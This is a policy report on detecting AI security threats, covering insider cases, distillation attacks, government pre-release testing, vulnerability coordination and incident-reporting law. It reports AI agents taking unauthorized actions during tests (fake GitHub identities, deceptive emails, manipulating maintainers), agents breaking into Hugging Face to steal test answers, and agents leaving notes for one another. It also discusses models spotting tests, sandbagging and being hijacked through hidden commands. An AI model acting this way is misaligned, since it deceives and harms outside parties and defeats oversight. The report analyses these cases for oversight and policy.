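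The first clear sign in the main insider case of 2026 was a thumb-sized recorder that OpenAI's security staff found on 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. It was in a San Francisco conference room that the company used for leadership meetings and government briefings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026). The FBI arrested one of the company's engineers on 9 October. The charge is using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications, according to the Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026).

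The criminal complaint describes earlier traces, and the Tribune's *FBI arrests Saudi National for allegedly installing hidden audio recorder* reports most of them. Someone apparently installed the recorder around 28 September. Before then, the engineer allegedly used a workplace tool to look up meeting rooms, calendars and where executives sat. From 24 September, someone using a chatbot account associated with his wife submitted prompts about building, hiding and encrypting a recorder, some of which included the network address of the device OpenAI later found. After the discovery, the company put a camera in the room, and on 5 October it allegedly filmed him looking behind the television. Security staff found a similar device in his bag at about the same time.

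There were signs several days before the installation, but they seem to have become useful only after the device was found, because looking up a meeting room is normal behaviour. OpenAI said it used AI to identify the employee, which suggests that AI is already useful for searching records after a discovery, though it does not show that AI could have identified him beforehand.

It is also unclear whether this was espionage. IANS's *OpenAI engineer held in US over secret recorder* noted in mid-October that the complaint did not establish that the Saudi government had directed the engineer or that any recording had reached a foreign government. Prosecutors later alleged that he had been in contact with the Saudi royal family. They also said that a Saudi military official had bought plane tickets for his wife and son, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*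 (2026). His lawyer contests the prosecutors' account and points out that they did not charge him with acting as a foreign agent. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data, but monitoring only files would not detect a bug recording conversations in a meeting room.

AI agents complicate detection because they also hold passwords and permissions inside the company. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked research into AI systems attacking their own hosting infrastructure among the ten most cost-effective priorities. Rosen and Covino suggest giving each AI agent used by federal agencies its own identifier, with specific permissions. An investigator could then tell which agent did what, and the agency could withdraw that agent's access without stopping the others.

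### Distillation attacks

A distillation attack involves no break-in, and each request can look like ordinary use, so the attack can be detected only from patterns across accounts. Hundreds of new customers may share a payment method, send almost identical prompts at the same hours, and ask the model to explain its reasoning on the skills a rival would want to copy. The developer normally sees this first because it holds the customer logs.

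Anthropic published the most detailed account in February 2026. It accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges. According to Anthropic, one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customer requests to hide it. Anthropic said it identified the companies from network addresses and other technical data, partly with help from industry partners. Outsiders could not check that data, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accused.

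Bloomberg reported in January 2025 that security researchers at Microsoft, a cloud provider, had seen people they believed to be linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's paid interface. Microsoft told OpenAI. A company that serves several developers can see an attacker move from one to another, while each developer sees only its own traffic.

### Which attackers a developer can detect unaided

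In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues at RAND tried to measure how well a developer can protect itself. They identified 38 ways of attacking a system that holds weights, estimated which attackers could use each one, and defined five security levels. A system at a given level can probably stop attackers at that level and below.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
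|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 professionals, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 professionals, several years, up to $1 billion |

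The security levels describe what a system can withstand, which differs slightly from what its owner can notice. A developer might see a theft in progress and be unable to stop it, but an attacker who can get past the defences can usually hide the traces too. A developer at SL2 should notice amateurs and ordinary criminals, but would need some luck to catch a careful insider. To detect the state operations associated with SL4 and SL5, it would probably need a warning from someone who can observe the attacker.

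Leading companies have not been close to SL5, the top security level. Nevo noted that, in policies from early 2025, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI had made no concrete security commitments for a comparable danger. Both companies have had good reason to tighten their security since. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* also puts current best practice below SL5. The task force wants American developers to be able to reach SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. It thinks that, on the present course, AI will probably automate much of AI research before any developer reaches that level.

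Part of the reason is that a developer bears only a fraction of the harm if a foreign state misuses its model, and a company that spends heavily on security can fall behind competitors that don't. A separate RAND report discusses how competitive pressure affects companies' voluntary commitments. Nevo therefore wants the government to develop the necessary tools even if nobody uses them straight away. He also proposes that the NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command attack important AI systems every quarter as an exercise, sometimes with an employee's password. This seems one of the better ideas for detection, because it would show whether a developer notices the kind of intruder it has never knowingly faced.

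### From signs to warnings

Analysts need a way to judge what separate signs, such as a strange login and a rumour from abroad, mean together. During the Cold War, intelligence agencies developed a method called indicators and warning to detect preparations for an invasion. Analysts list in advance the observable signs that would precede the event they fear, and set a threshold for each. Officials then agree what they will do when a sign crosses its threshold. The table applies this method to AI, with invented thresholds.

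| Sign | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Data leaving the storage that holds model weights | 10 gigabytes in a day to an address not on the approved list | The developer cuts the connection and checks within an hour |
| New customer accounts that behave alike | 500 accounts with the same payment details or nearly identical prompts | The developer limits the accounts and warns other developers |
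| A foreign agency recruiting staff at AI companies | Two independent intelligence reports | The government briefs the companies' security chiefs |
| A foreign model closing the gap in hacking ability | Less than three months behind the best American model | Officials consider tighter export controls and speed up defensive work |

Rosen and Covino propose a federal version of the last row. The DNI's office, working with CAISI and the National Cyber Director, would choose measures that show when AI capabilities are approaching a level of national security concern, and would tie those measures to responses such as stronger export controls or more investment in automated defence. A dedicated team would track other countries' computing infrastructure, models, research and movements of skilled people. In their memo, they put China's AI industry seven to eight months behind the American frontier,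 a gap that would be obvious to monitor. They propose no thresholds, which would be the hardest part to agree on.

An older plan, the Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, starts from what developers discover. It divides the work among finders, who discover a dangerous ability in a model; coordinators, who sort the reports; and defenders, who act on them. If a company found that its model could break into computer systems on its own, for example, it would tell a coordinating office in the Commerce Department, which would alert CISA. CISA would check the claim and arrange for infrastructure operators to use the same model to find and fix their own weaknesses. A threat to hundreds or thousands of lives would go to the president and the National Security Council. The federation estimated that the office would need $8 million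 a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. The plan relied partly on reporting duties under Biden's Executive Order 14110, which has since been revoked.

Agreeing on thresholds beforehand prevents some arguments when a threat appears. When AI companies made discoveries that could weaken encryption, for example, the NSA described these discoveries and possible advances in quantum computing together as a "significant threat". But in a joint statement, the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office denied that AI had yet created an "immediate and widespread threat" to encryption, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. Both statements can be true, but an agreed scale would be more useful to someone who runs a computer system and has to decide whether to replace its encryption this month.

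Thresholds also have drawbacks. An attacker who learns that the alarm sounds at 10 gigabytes a day can avoid it by taking nine. AI also changes quickly, so a list from last year may include many signs that no longer matter. Officials would have to keep the thresholds secret, revise them often, and still let analysts raise concerns that aren't on the list.

### NSPM-11 and the AI Security Center

In NSPM-11, Trump ordered part of the intelligence work that such a system needs. He told the director of national intelligence to prioritise collecting and analysing information on foreign AI that threatens US national security, economic security or competitiveness. The order covers everything from chips to applications, as well as foreign AI policies. The White House also told the secretary of state to develop a strategy for sharing the findings with allies.

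This is an order to collect information, and the published text specifies no response to any finding. It also sets no deadline for the DNI's task, although many of the memorandum's other tasks have one. The wording mainly covers what other countries build and how they use it, which is slightly different from a foreign plan to steal an American model. The agencies can presumably investigate such a plan under their general counterintelligence powers.

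The NSA's AI Security Center is the link to the companies. It is part of the agency's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which works with private companies. The NSA created the AI center in 2023, after a study identified theft and sabotage of AI models as a major national security challenge, according to a report quoted by Schneier in *NSA AI Security Center*. The center has since changed its name to use the new official term for AI, as NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* shows.

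Besides threat intelligence, vetting help, exercises and data centre security, the centre's partnerships with developers may include joint research that a company could not do alone and technical support like that given to defence contractors.

The intelligence is probably the most valuable item, because a company cannot buy it elsewhere. The Washington Times (2024) gave an example from another industry. The NSA knew that hackers were targeting a specific capability offered by a company working with the collaboration centre. The agency obtained one of the devices, had its experts examine it, and worked with four companies at once to reduce the danger. The victims might eventually have found the attack in their own logs, but the agency knew what to look for. The AI centre also publishes general advice. In October, NSA (2026) announced guidance with CAISI and other agencies on preparing for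 and managing AI incidents.

Companies take part voluntarily, because a presidential memorandum cannot make a private firm open its network to a spy agency. The administration also prefers voluntary participation. Starks (2026), in *National cyber director*, reported that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross has warned against overregulating AI and called for closer work with industry. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, says the more basic reason is that the government depends on AI it neither owns nor can replicate, so it has to attract the companies with contracts and security help.

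Outsiders cannot easily tell how well this works. The NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all the models" but did not say which companies were taking part in its voluntary testing programme, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026). A company with weak security may be the least willing to let the NSA examine its systems. Rosen and Covino want the NSA to extend its voluntary detection service to frontier developers and the data centres that hold their weights, but this would help only those that sign up.

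### Why most alarms about insiders are false

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company installs a good system for detecting insider threats and screens 10,000 people, 10 of whom are real threats. The system catches 90% of the real threats and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

It therefore flags 9 of the 10 insiders. It also flags 1% of the 9,990 innocent people, which is about 100. Of the roughly 109 people on the list, only 9 are insiders, so the chance that a flagged person is one is about 8%:

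(0.001 × 0.9) ÷ (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.083

The share of flagged people who are real insiders is much lower than the figure near 90% that many people expect. Real insiders are so rare that even a small error rate among innocent staff produces far more false alerts than correct ones. If only 1 person in 10,000 were an insider, the share would fall to about 1%. Nobody knows the true proportion of insiders at an AI company, so a firm's estimate of how reliable its alerts are is partly a guess.

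If a second, independent test with the same accuracy also flags the person, the probability rises from 8% to about 89%. In practice, the tests often aren't independent. An engineer working late before a deadline may trigger one alert for being in the building at midnight and another for downloading a large file, and both have the same innocent explanation.

A simple rule for responding to a suspected threat is to act when the probability that the threat is real, multiplied by the loss the action would avoid, exceeds the cost of acting. Suppose a suspected theft has an 8.3% chance of being real and would cost $50 million. A discreet inquiry would prevent half the loss from a real theft and costs $50,000, including the harm to an innocent person. Its expected benefit is 8.3% of $25 million, or about $2.1 million, so the inquiry is easily worth it. Shutting down the company's computing cluster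 would prevent 90% of the loss but costs $10 million. Its expected benefit is 8.3% of $45 million, or about $3.7 million, so the shutdown isn't justified.

The shutdown would pass this test once the probability exceeded 22% ($10 million divided by $45 million), but it might still be a mistake. If the company can prevent nearly all the loss by suspending one person's access, only the small additional loss that the shutdown prevents should count in its favour.

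The rule is also easy to abuse. If someone says the theft would cost $1 billion, the same 8% suspicion justifies the shutdown several times over. Estimates of the harm from a stolen model vary enormously, and people who want drastic action will tend to choose the high ones, so a council should probably agree on the loss estimates before there is a suspect.

### What each observer misses

Developers can see their own networks but not what foreign agencies are planning. Intelligence agencies may know that a foreign service wants a particular model, but not that one of the developer's engineers has just made an unexplained copy of it. Either fact alone might not prompt a response, but the two together would be alarming. Rosen and Covino want the DNI's office to combine the two kinds of information, and the Super Intelligence Force could do some of this while it exists. Both arrangements depend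 on what companies must or choose to report, and on whether their staff may see secret warnings.

Detection also has a gap inside the United States, because American law restricts the NSA's surveillance at home, and foreign hackers know this. The Russian hackers behind the SolarWinds intrusions of 2020 ran part of their operation from servers on American soil, and a private security company discovered them after finding that it had been hacked itself. A thief could use the same gap by sending stolen model weights to a rented server in Virginia before moving them abroad. The cloud provider that owned the server might be the only one able to notice.

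Closer monitoring of staff would catch more insiders, but the burden falls mainly on people who have done nothing wrong. In the invented example, about 100 innocent employees come under suspicion for every 9 insiders the company finds. Some would lose access to their work during the inquiry, and a few might lose a promotion without learning why. Monitoring could also discourage employees from telling outsiders about safety problems at their company, since a whistleblower who copies documents leaves much the same traces as a spy.

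In the OpenAI case, part of the evidence came from an AI chatbot account associated with the suspect's wife. A company that runs a popular chatbot may hold the private questions of its own employees and their families, a difficulty that few other industries have. Scanning those questions constantly for potential insiders would be far more intrusive than searching them for a specific investigation after a device is found, and the calculation above suggests that most of the people flagged by constant scanning would be innocent.

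Nationality does little to identify insiders. The suspect's lawyer has asked people not to make assumptions because his client is Saudi, and the arithmetic supports his request. Suppose that half of a company's researchers were born abroad and, at the extreme, that every real insider was among them. Knowing that a researcher was foreign-born would then raise the probability that they were an insider only from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500. The company would be treating half its researchers as suspects with almost no idea which of them to investigate.

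## How governments test new models for security risks

Monitoring reveals a threat only after someone has begun to act on it. By testing a new model before its release, a government can learn earlier what the model would let an attacker do and use the remaining time to repair the most exposed systems. In the United States, this work is based on Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026.

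### What Executive Order 14409 requires

The process starts with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which testers can score one model against another. The White House order gave three officials 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified benchmarking process for "advanced cyber capabilities". The officials are the treasury secretary, the secretary of war (acting through the NSA's director) and the secretary of homeland security (acting through CISA's director). They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order required them only to consult the Commerce Department's standards institute, CAISI's parent body.

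The NSA's director then decides which models have crossed the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and others. The director has no deadline and doesn't have to give reasons. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may never learn how its model scored. The order provides no appeal and, like most executive orders, creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

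Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank, objected that a company has no way to refuse the label, even though it can refuse to hand over its model, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The order attaches no penalty or duty to the label, which weakens his objection. But other officials could use the label, for instance if the Commerce Department treated it as grounds for export controls.

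A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". Under the order, this period ends when the first outside partners get the model, although press reports usually describe it as 30 days before public release. If a developer planned to give a model to selected banks on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, the government's access could begin on 1 September. The developer and the government choose the partners together. Early access is meant to let companies that run critical infrastructure use the model to find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers have it. Trump also told CISA to help smaller operators, such as rural hospitals and community banks, get access to security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

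Under the order's last clause on testing, nothing in that section authorizes a mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model. This limits how officials may use the order, but not their powers under other laws. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in the same month, the administration effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market by subjecting them to export controls, then worked with the company on security before letting them return. Horizon seems to have reported the same episode without naming the model. There is no sign that officials were punishing a refusal to cooperate, but developers deciding whether to volunteer a model now know that the government can effectively take it off the market without their consent.

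### What officials have done since June

| Step in the order | Who is responsible | Deadline | Publicly known by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury, consulting the NSA, CISA and others | 2 July | The White House announced it on 14 July |
| Classified benchmark and threshold | Treasury, NSA and CISA | 1 August | Very little, since the process is secret |
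| Designation of covered frontier models | The NSA's director | None | No designation appears to be public |
| Voluntary framework for access | Treasury, NSA and CISA | 1 August | The White House says it met the deadline but has not published the text |

A White House official said the framework was complete on time, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, officials went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and others. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that officials did not let anyone scan or photograph the document, so the companies have had to rely largely on memory. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

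Outsiders know about the framework's contents mostly from people who attended the meetings. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on the day of the August meeting, that the framework covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps to itself) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define either of those last two terms, and in September one source summed up the government's definition to Axios as "you know what I mean". Under the order, by contrast, a score for hacking ability decides whether a model is covered. The framework's wording may be loose because the real threshold is in the classified benchmark, but that doesn't help a company work out whether its next model will qualify.

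During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and employees' access would be limited. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, took this limit to mean that the company's own staff would lose some or all use of the model. If she is right, a company could lose up to a month's work with its best system, giving it a strong reason to decline the review or ask for a shorter one.

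Officials reportedly want to test models as close to launch as possible. This makes technical sense because further training can change what a model can do, so a result for an early version may not apply to the one the public gets. But if testers find a serious problem in the last week before launch, they will be asking the company to delay a product it has already scheduled.

The government was testing models before the framework existed. Forlini reported that it worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and that Google gave it early access to a model called 3.5 Flash Cyber. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* predicted that the framework would mirror these reviews. Curi's October report shows that the reviews continued, but outsiders can't tell whether they follow the framework, which models the NSA has designated, or who the trusted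 partners are. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that in August it was unclear whether the partners would include any foreign government, and that Britain and the European Union did not say.

### Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws

Knowing that a model can break into computers helps only if somebody repairs the computers. The Treasury's clearinghouse, which the White House announced in July as Gold Eagle, is responsible for coordinating those repairs. AI tools can report flaws faster than people can sort them, and several organizations scanning the same software will often find the same flaw.

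Suppose a bank's AI model finds a flaw in a widely used database program. Based on the descriptions published so far, its report would go through roughly these steps.

1. The bank submits the flaw through VINCE, an online platform that the government runs with Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Anyone can use it, and reports can be anonymous, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*.
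2. Gold Eagle checks that the flaw is real and merges duplicate reports. Another law firm's guide, *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, describes this as a way to streamline the disclosure process that CISA already had.
3. Gold Eagle decides how urgent the repair is. The government does not seem to have published a formula. Security teams usually consider how much control the flaw gives an attacker, how many systems contain it and whether criminals are already using it.
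4. The company that makes the program receives the details and writes a patch. If the bank left its contact details, it can join the discussion.
5. The flaw and the suggested remedy appear on VINCE for everyone to see.

The last step is necessary but risky. Users need to know that they should install the patch, but attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw, and AI makes that comparison faster. Anyone who has not installed the patch is then in more danger than before. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that Gold Eagle mainly coordinates and does not direct companies to fix anything. A rural hospital without security staff might be unable to act on even an excellent warning.

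At the launch, the administration had not said which agency would run Gold Eagle day to day, how it would protect the data, or how it would fit with CISA's existing programmes. Data protection is the most important of these questions, because a list of unrepaired flaws in American infrastructure would be very valuable to a foreign intelligence service. CISA has since explained, at least partly, how Gold Eagle fits with its programmes. Gold Eagle works inside VINCE, where it speeds up the first sorting of reports, and supplements private efforts to find and fix flaws, according to GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*.

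Gold Eagle is operating, but it's hard to say how well. The White House's launch statement, *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination*, said it had already begun to take in and rank flaws. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts said the government's promises were overblown, though they thought Gold Eagle could help organizations decide what to repair first. No figures seem to be public on how many flaws it has handled or how long repairs took. The most useful figure would be how long it takes after a flaw is reported for most affected systems to be patched, because attackers can use the flaw during that time.

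Its legal basis was also temporary. Companies that share information about cyber threats rely on protections in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, including some protection from lawsuits. The National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* warned in July that these protections were authorized only until 30 September 2026. Congress had already let them lapse for several weeks in autumn 2025. A company's lawyers may hesitate to report a flaw in a customer's system if the protections could lapse again.

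### Why the benchmark is secret

A published test loses its value quickly. Developers train models on text from the internet, so the questions and answers can end up in the training data even if nobody intends to cheat. A model that has seen the answers will score well without having the skill. A developer that wanted to avoid having its model labelled a security risk could train it to fail those tasks. Good tests of hacking ability also show attackers which techniques the government considers dangerous, and perhaps which kinds of system it thinks are easiest to break into.

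But secrecy makes errors harder to find. Benchmarks often contain faulty tasks, such as a simulated server that no one could break into because of a configuration mistake. When a test is public, developers complain and researchers find the fault. With this secret test, a developer may not know that its model failed a broken task, and outside scientists can't repeat the test. The NSA could flag a harmless model or, worse, miss a dangerous one, and a council that received only the verdict couldn't know how often either happens.

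The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to accept claims about AI solely on faith in institutions.

 

The NSA could make much of that evidence public without revealing the tasks. It could publish the kinds of skill it tests, how many attempts each model gets and how often repeated tests agree, and let a few outside experts with security clearances examine the rest. The arguments for secrecy are also much weaker for the framework than for the benchmark. Nobody can train a model on the rules about who may use it during a review, and the White House official who spoke to Axios in August treated the framework as unclassified.

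### What Britain publishes

Britain's AI Security Institute publishes many of its results but keeps many of its tasks private. In April 2026 it reported on Anthropic's Mythos Preview. One test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. The institute estimated that a human would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

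The comparison between models is the most useful part of this result for a council. The institute gave different models the same task, so an easier test is unlikely to explain the improvement. The institute also showed that a model could combine many skills into a complete attack, which is a good reason to speed up repairs to ordinary company networks.

The success rate itself is much less certain. With only ten attempts, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 7% to 65%. Nor does a 30% success rate mean that defenders are safe 70% of the time, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten would be 97%:

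1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97

On a real network, though, the first failed attempt might alert the defenders. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the result does not show that Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended company.

Long attacks also make progress look sudden. Suppose, for simplicity, that every step is equally hard. A model that succeeds at each step 96.3% of the time will finish all 32 steps about 30% of the time. At 99% per step, it will finish about 72% of the time. A council that waited for complete attacks to become common would have little warning, so it should also track the average number of steps models complete.

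The institute also reported that in July, during its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. According to Nolan, the models created fake identities on the software platform GitHub, tried to manipulate the people who maintain real software, and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off important safeguards. It said the actions came from a few connected behaviours, not 19 separate incidents, and it is now building network controls and real-time monitoring.

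Other testers can learn from that mistake because the institute disclosed it. The NSA's testers could make the same mistake, and under a classified process the public might never hear of it.

### What the tests miss

The American framework depends on a planned release, so a model that a company uses only internally may never reach the government. This gap is serious because the Hugging Face attack involved an unreleased OpenAI model. Nolan relays an account that OpenAI's researchers traced the incident back to early May, when agents struggling with security tasks began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. A review shortly before launch would have come too late. To cover such models, the government would need access when a company first uses a powerful model internally, which developers would probably resist more strongly than a pre-release review.

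The order also covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not meet its definition, though the framework's reference to "national security risks" may be broader. In a collection of expert reactions from IAPS, Brianna Rosen saw the order as a foundation the government could build on as capabilities grow. That is plausible for the procedures, since a secure place to examine a model would be useful for any kind of test. But biological testing needs different experts, and the order names no role for the health department.

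The framework also doesn't cover open models, whose weights anyone can download. These include some of China's best models, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen. The framework relies on companies wanting the US government's goodwill, which China doesn't care about, according to a source in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). In August, Mitchell reported in *SCOOP* (2026) that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models. The NSA can test these models without an extension by downloading the weights, but only after release, when nobody can recall the copies. The results are therefore useful mainly for deciding what to repair.

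Finally, a model may recognize that it is being tested. In 2025 Needham and colleagues asked leading models to tell records of tests from records of real use (*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*). The best did far better than chance, though not as well as humans. The study does not show that models use this ability to deceive testers. But a model that behaved well only when it suspected a test would look safer than it is, and one that deliberately did badly at hacking tasks could stay below the NSA's threshold.

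Testers can look for hidden ability by training the model further on similar tasks and seeing whether its score jumps. They can also make the tests harder to distinguish from real work. But realistic tests can be dangerous, as the British institute discovered when it connected its tests to the internet.

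## What AI developers must report after an incident, and how fast

The British institute chose to disclose its testing accident. When an AI developer has a similar accident, outsiders usually depend on the developer to tell them. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require developers to report some incidents. The US government has so far published only voluntary guidance, but it is designing a reporting system.

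### The choices in a reporting rule

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) describes seven ways reporting systems can differ, including who reports to whom, whether harm must already have happened and whether reporters stay anonymous. For a security council, the most important choice is what counts as an incident.

Some rules define an incident by its harm, such as deaths or damage, and others by what the AI system did. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), the voluntary guidance that CAISI helped to write, takes the second approach. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break the limits its operator set. An agent that leaves its test environment can therefore cause a control incident even if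 it does no damage.

The guidance treats an agent as instructed even if an attacker hijacked it, for instance by hiding commands on a web page it read. An executive of the security company Mitiga calls this a blind spot in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* His company sells security services to potential victims, but his criticism is reasonable, because investigators may need weeks to learn whether an agent was hijacked, and a company could use that uncertainty as a reason to delay reporting.

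A rule must also say when the reporting period begins. It can begin when the incident happens, when the company discovers it, or when the company decides that the incident meets the legal definition. The third option gives the company's lawyers time to argue about the definition before any deadline applies.

Who receives an incident report affects the response. A regulator can punish the developer, a security agency can look for the same attack elsewhere, and the victim can change its passwords, but a report that reaches only one of them may not help the others.

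Near misses are events that could have become incidents but did not. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) argues that near misses can reveal what repeatedly comes close to failing, whereas an accident reveals what failed once. But there are many more near misses than accidents, so an agency with a small staff could miss the serious reports among the trivial ones.

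A reporting rule can allow or forbid using a report against the company that filed it. A useful report explains what failed, what the engineers knew and when they knew it, the same facts a plaintiff or prosecutor would want to prove.

### The rules as they stand

The table covers the main AI rules and two American rules on cyber incidents.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
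| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour cases, police or another suitable authority | Up to $1 million per violation for large developers |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | The same | 72 hours after the developer determines that one occurred | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
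| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | A "serious incident" | "Without undue delay" | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU code of practice, for companies that sign it | The same, sorted by type | 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The same | None of its own, but the Act still applies |
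| Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 | A substantial cyber incident at a company in a critical sector | 72 hours after the company reasonably believes it occurred; 24 hours after paying a ransom | CISA | A subpoena, then court action |
| Securities and Exchange Commission rule of 2023 | A cyber incident at a listed company that is material to investors | Four business days after the company decides it is material | The public, through a filing | Fines and other enforcement |

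The code's deadlines run from the day the developer learns that its model was involved. Signatories must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after it is resolved.

California and New York define a critical safety incident in the same words, as does Illinois in its SB 315. There are four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
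- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

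The first item should worry a security council, because if a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to tell California until someone was hurt. By then the government would have missed its best chance to warn other developers or look for the stolen weights.

The European rules are broader. The AI Act covers breaches of fundamental rights and serious damage to property or the environment as well as injuries, and the code mentions cyberattacks and models that copy out their own weights. The European Commission has been able to fine developers under these provisions since August 2026, but it has little experience enforcing them.

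Neither of the two cyber rules clearly covers a developer whose agent breaks into somebody else's network. Congress wrote the 2022 act for companies that suffer an attack, such as hospitals or power companies, and the securities rule similarly concerns attacks on a listed company's own systems. The 2022 act's duties also begin only when CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA published a draft in 2024 and missed its October 2025 deadline to finish it.

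### Why the Hugging Face break-in may not have been reportable

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026), of the research institute LawAI, applied the state definition to the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The agents were apparently looking for the answers to a test. Nobody died or was injured, and the financial damage was limited, so only the fourth item on the list could apply.

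That item has three parts, and Arnold and Llerena found each of them uncertain.

The first is deception. The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers. This may have been deceptive, or they may simply have used every available means to complete the task. It was unclear from public reports at the time whether they tried to hide what they were doing.

The second part excludes tests designed to provoke the behaviour. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability and had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. But it had designed the test for a closed environment and apparently did not expect an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena therefore think the incident arguably meets this part.

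The third part, materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to establish. The agents showed they could attack a company on their own, but an attack with limited losses falls far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

California officials later said that the incident did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities. Even if California had required a report, OpenAI would have had to give little more than the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualified and whether it involved internal use of the model. It would not have had to explain how secure the test environment was or whether there had been earlier warning signs.

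Arnold and Llerena's main criticism is that the law requires a report only once the developer knows how dangerous an incident was, which the report is supposed to help officials find out. They propose that developers report whatever would most change the government's understanding of the risk, including unexpected behaviour and security failures. Developers would always have to report model theft and loss of control, even if no harm resulted. Arnold and Llerena would allow longer deadlines for many incidents that do not need an urgent response. If rapid reporting would interfere with the developer's efforts to limit the damage, the law could require only a simple notice at first, and a fuller report once the incident is over or when officials ask for it.

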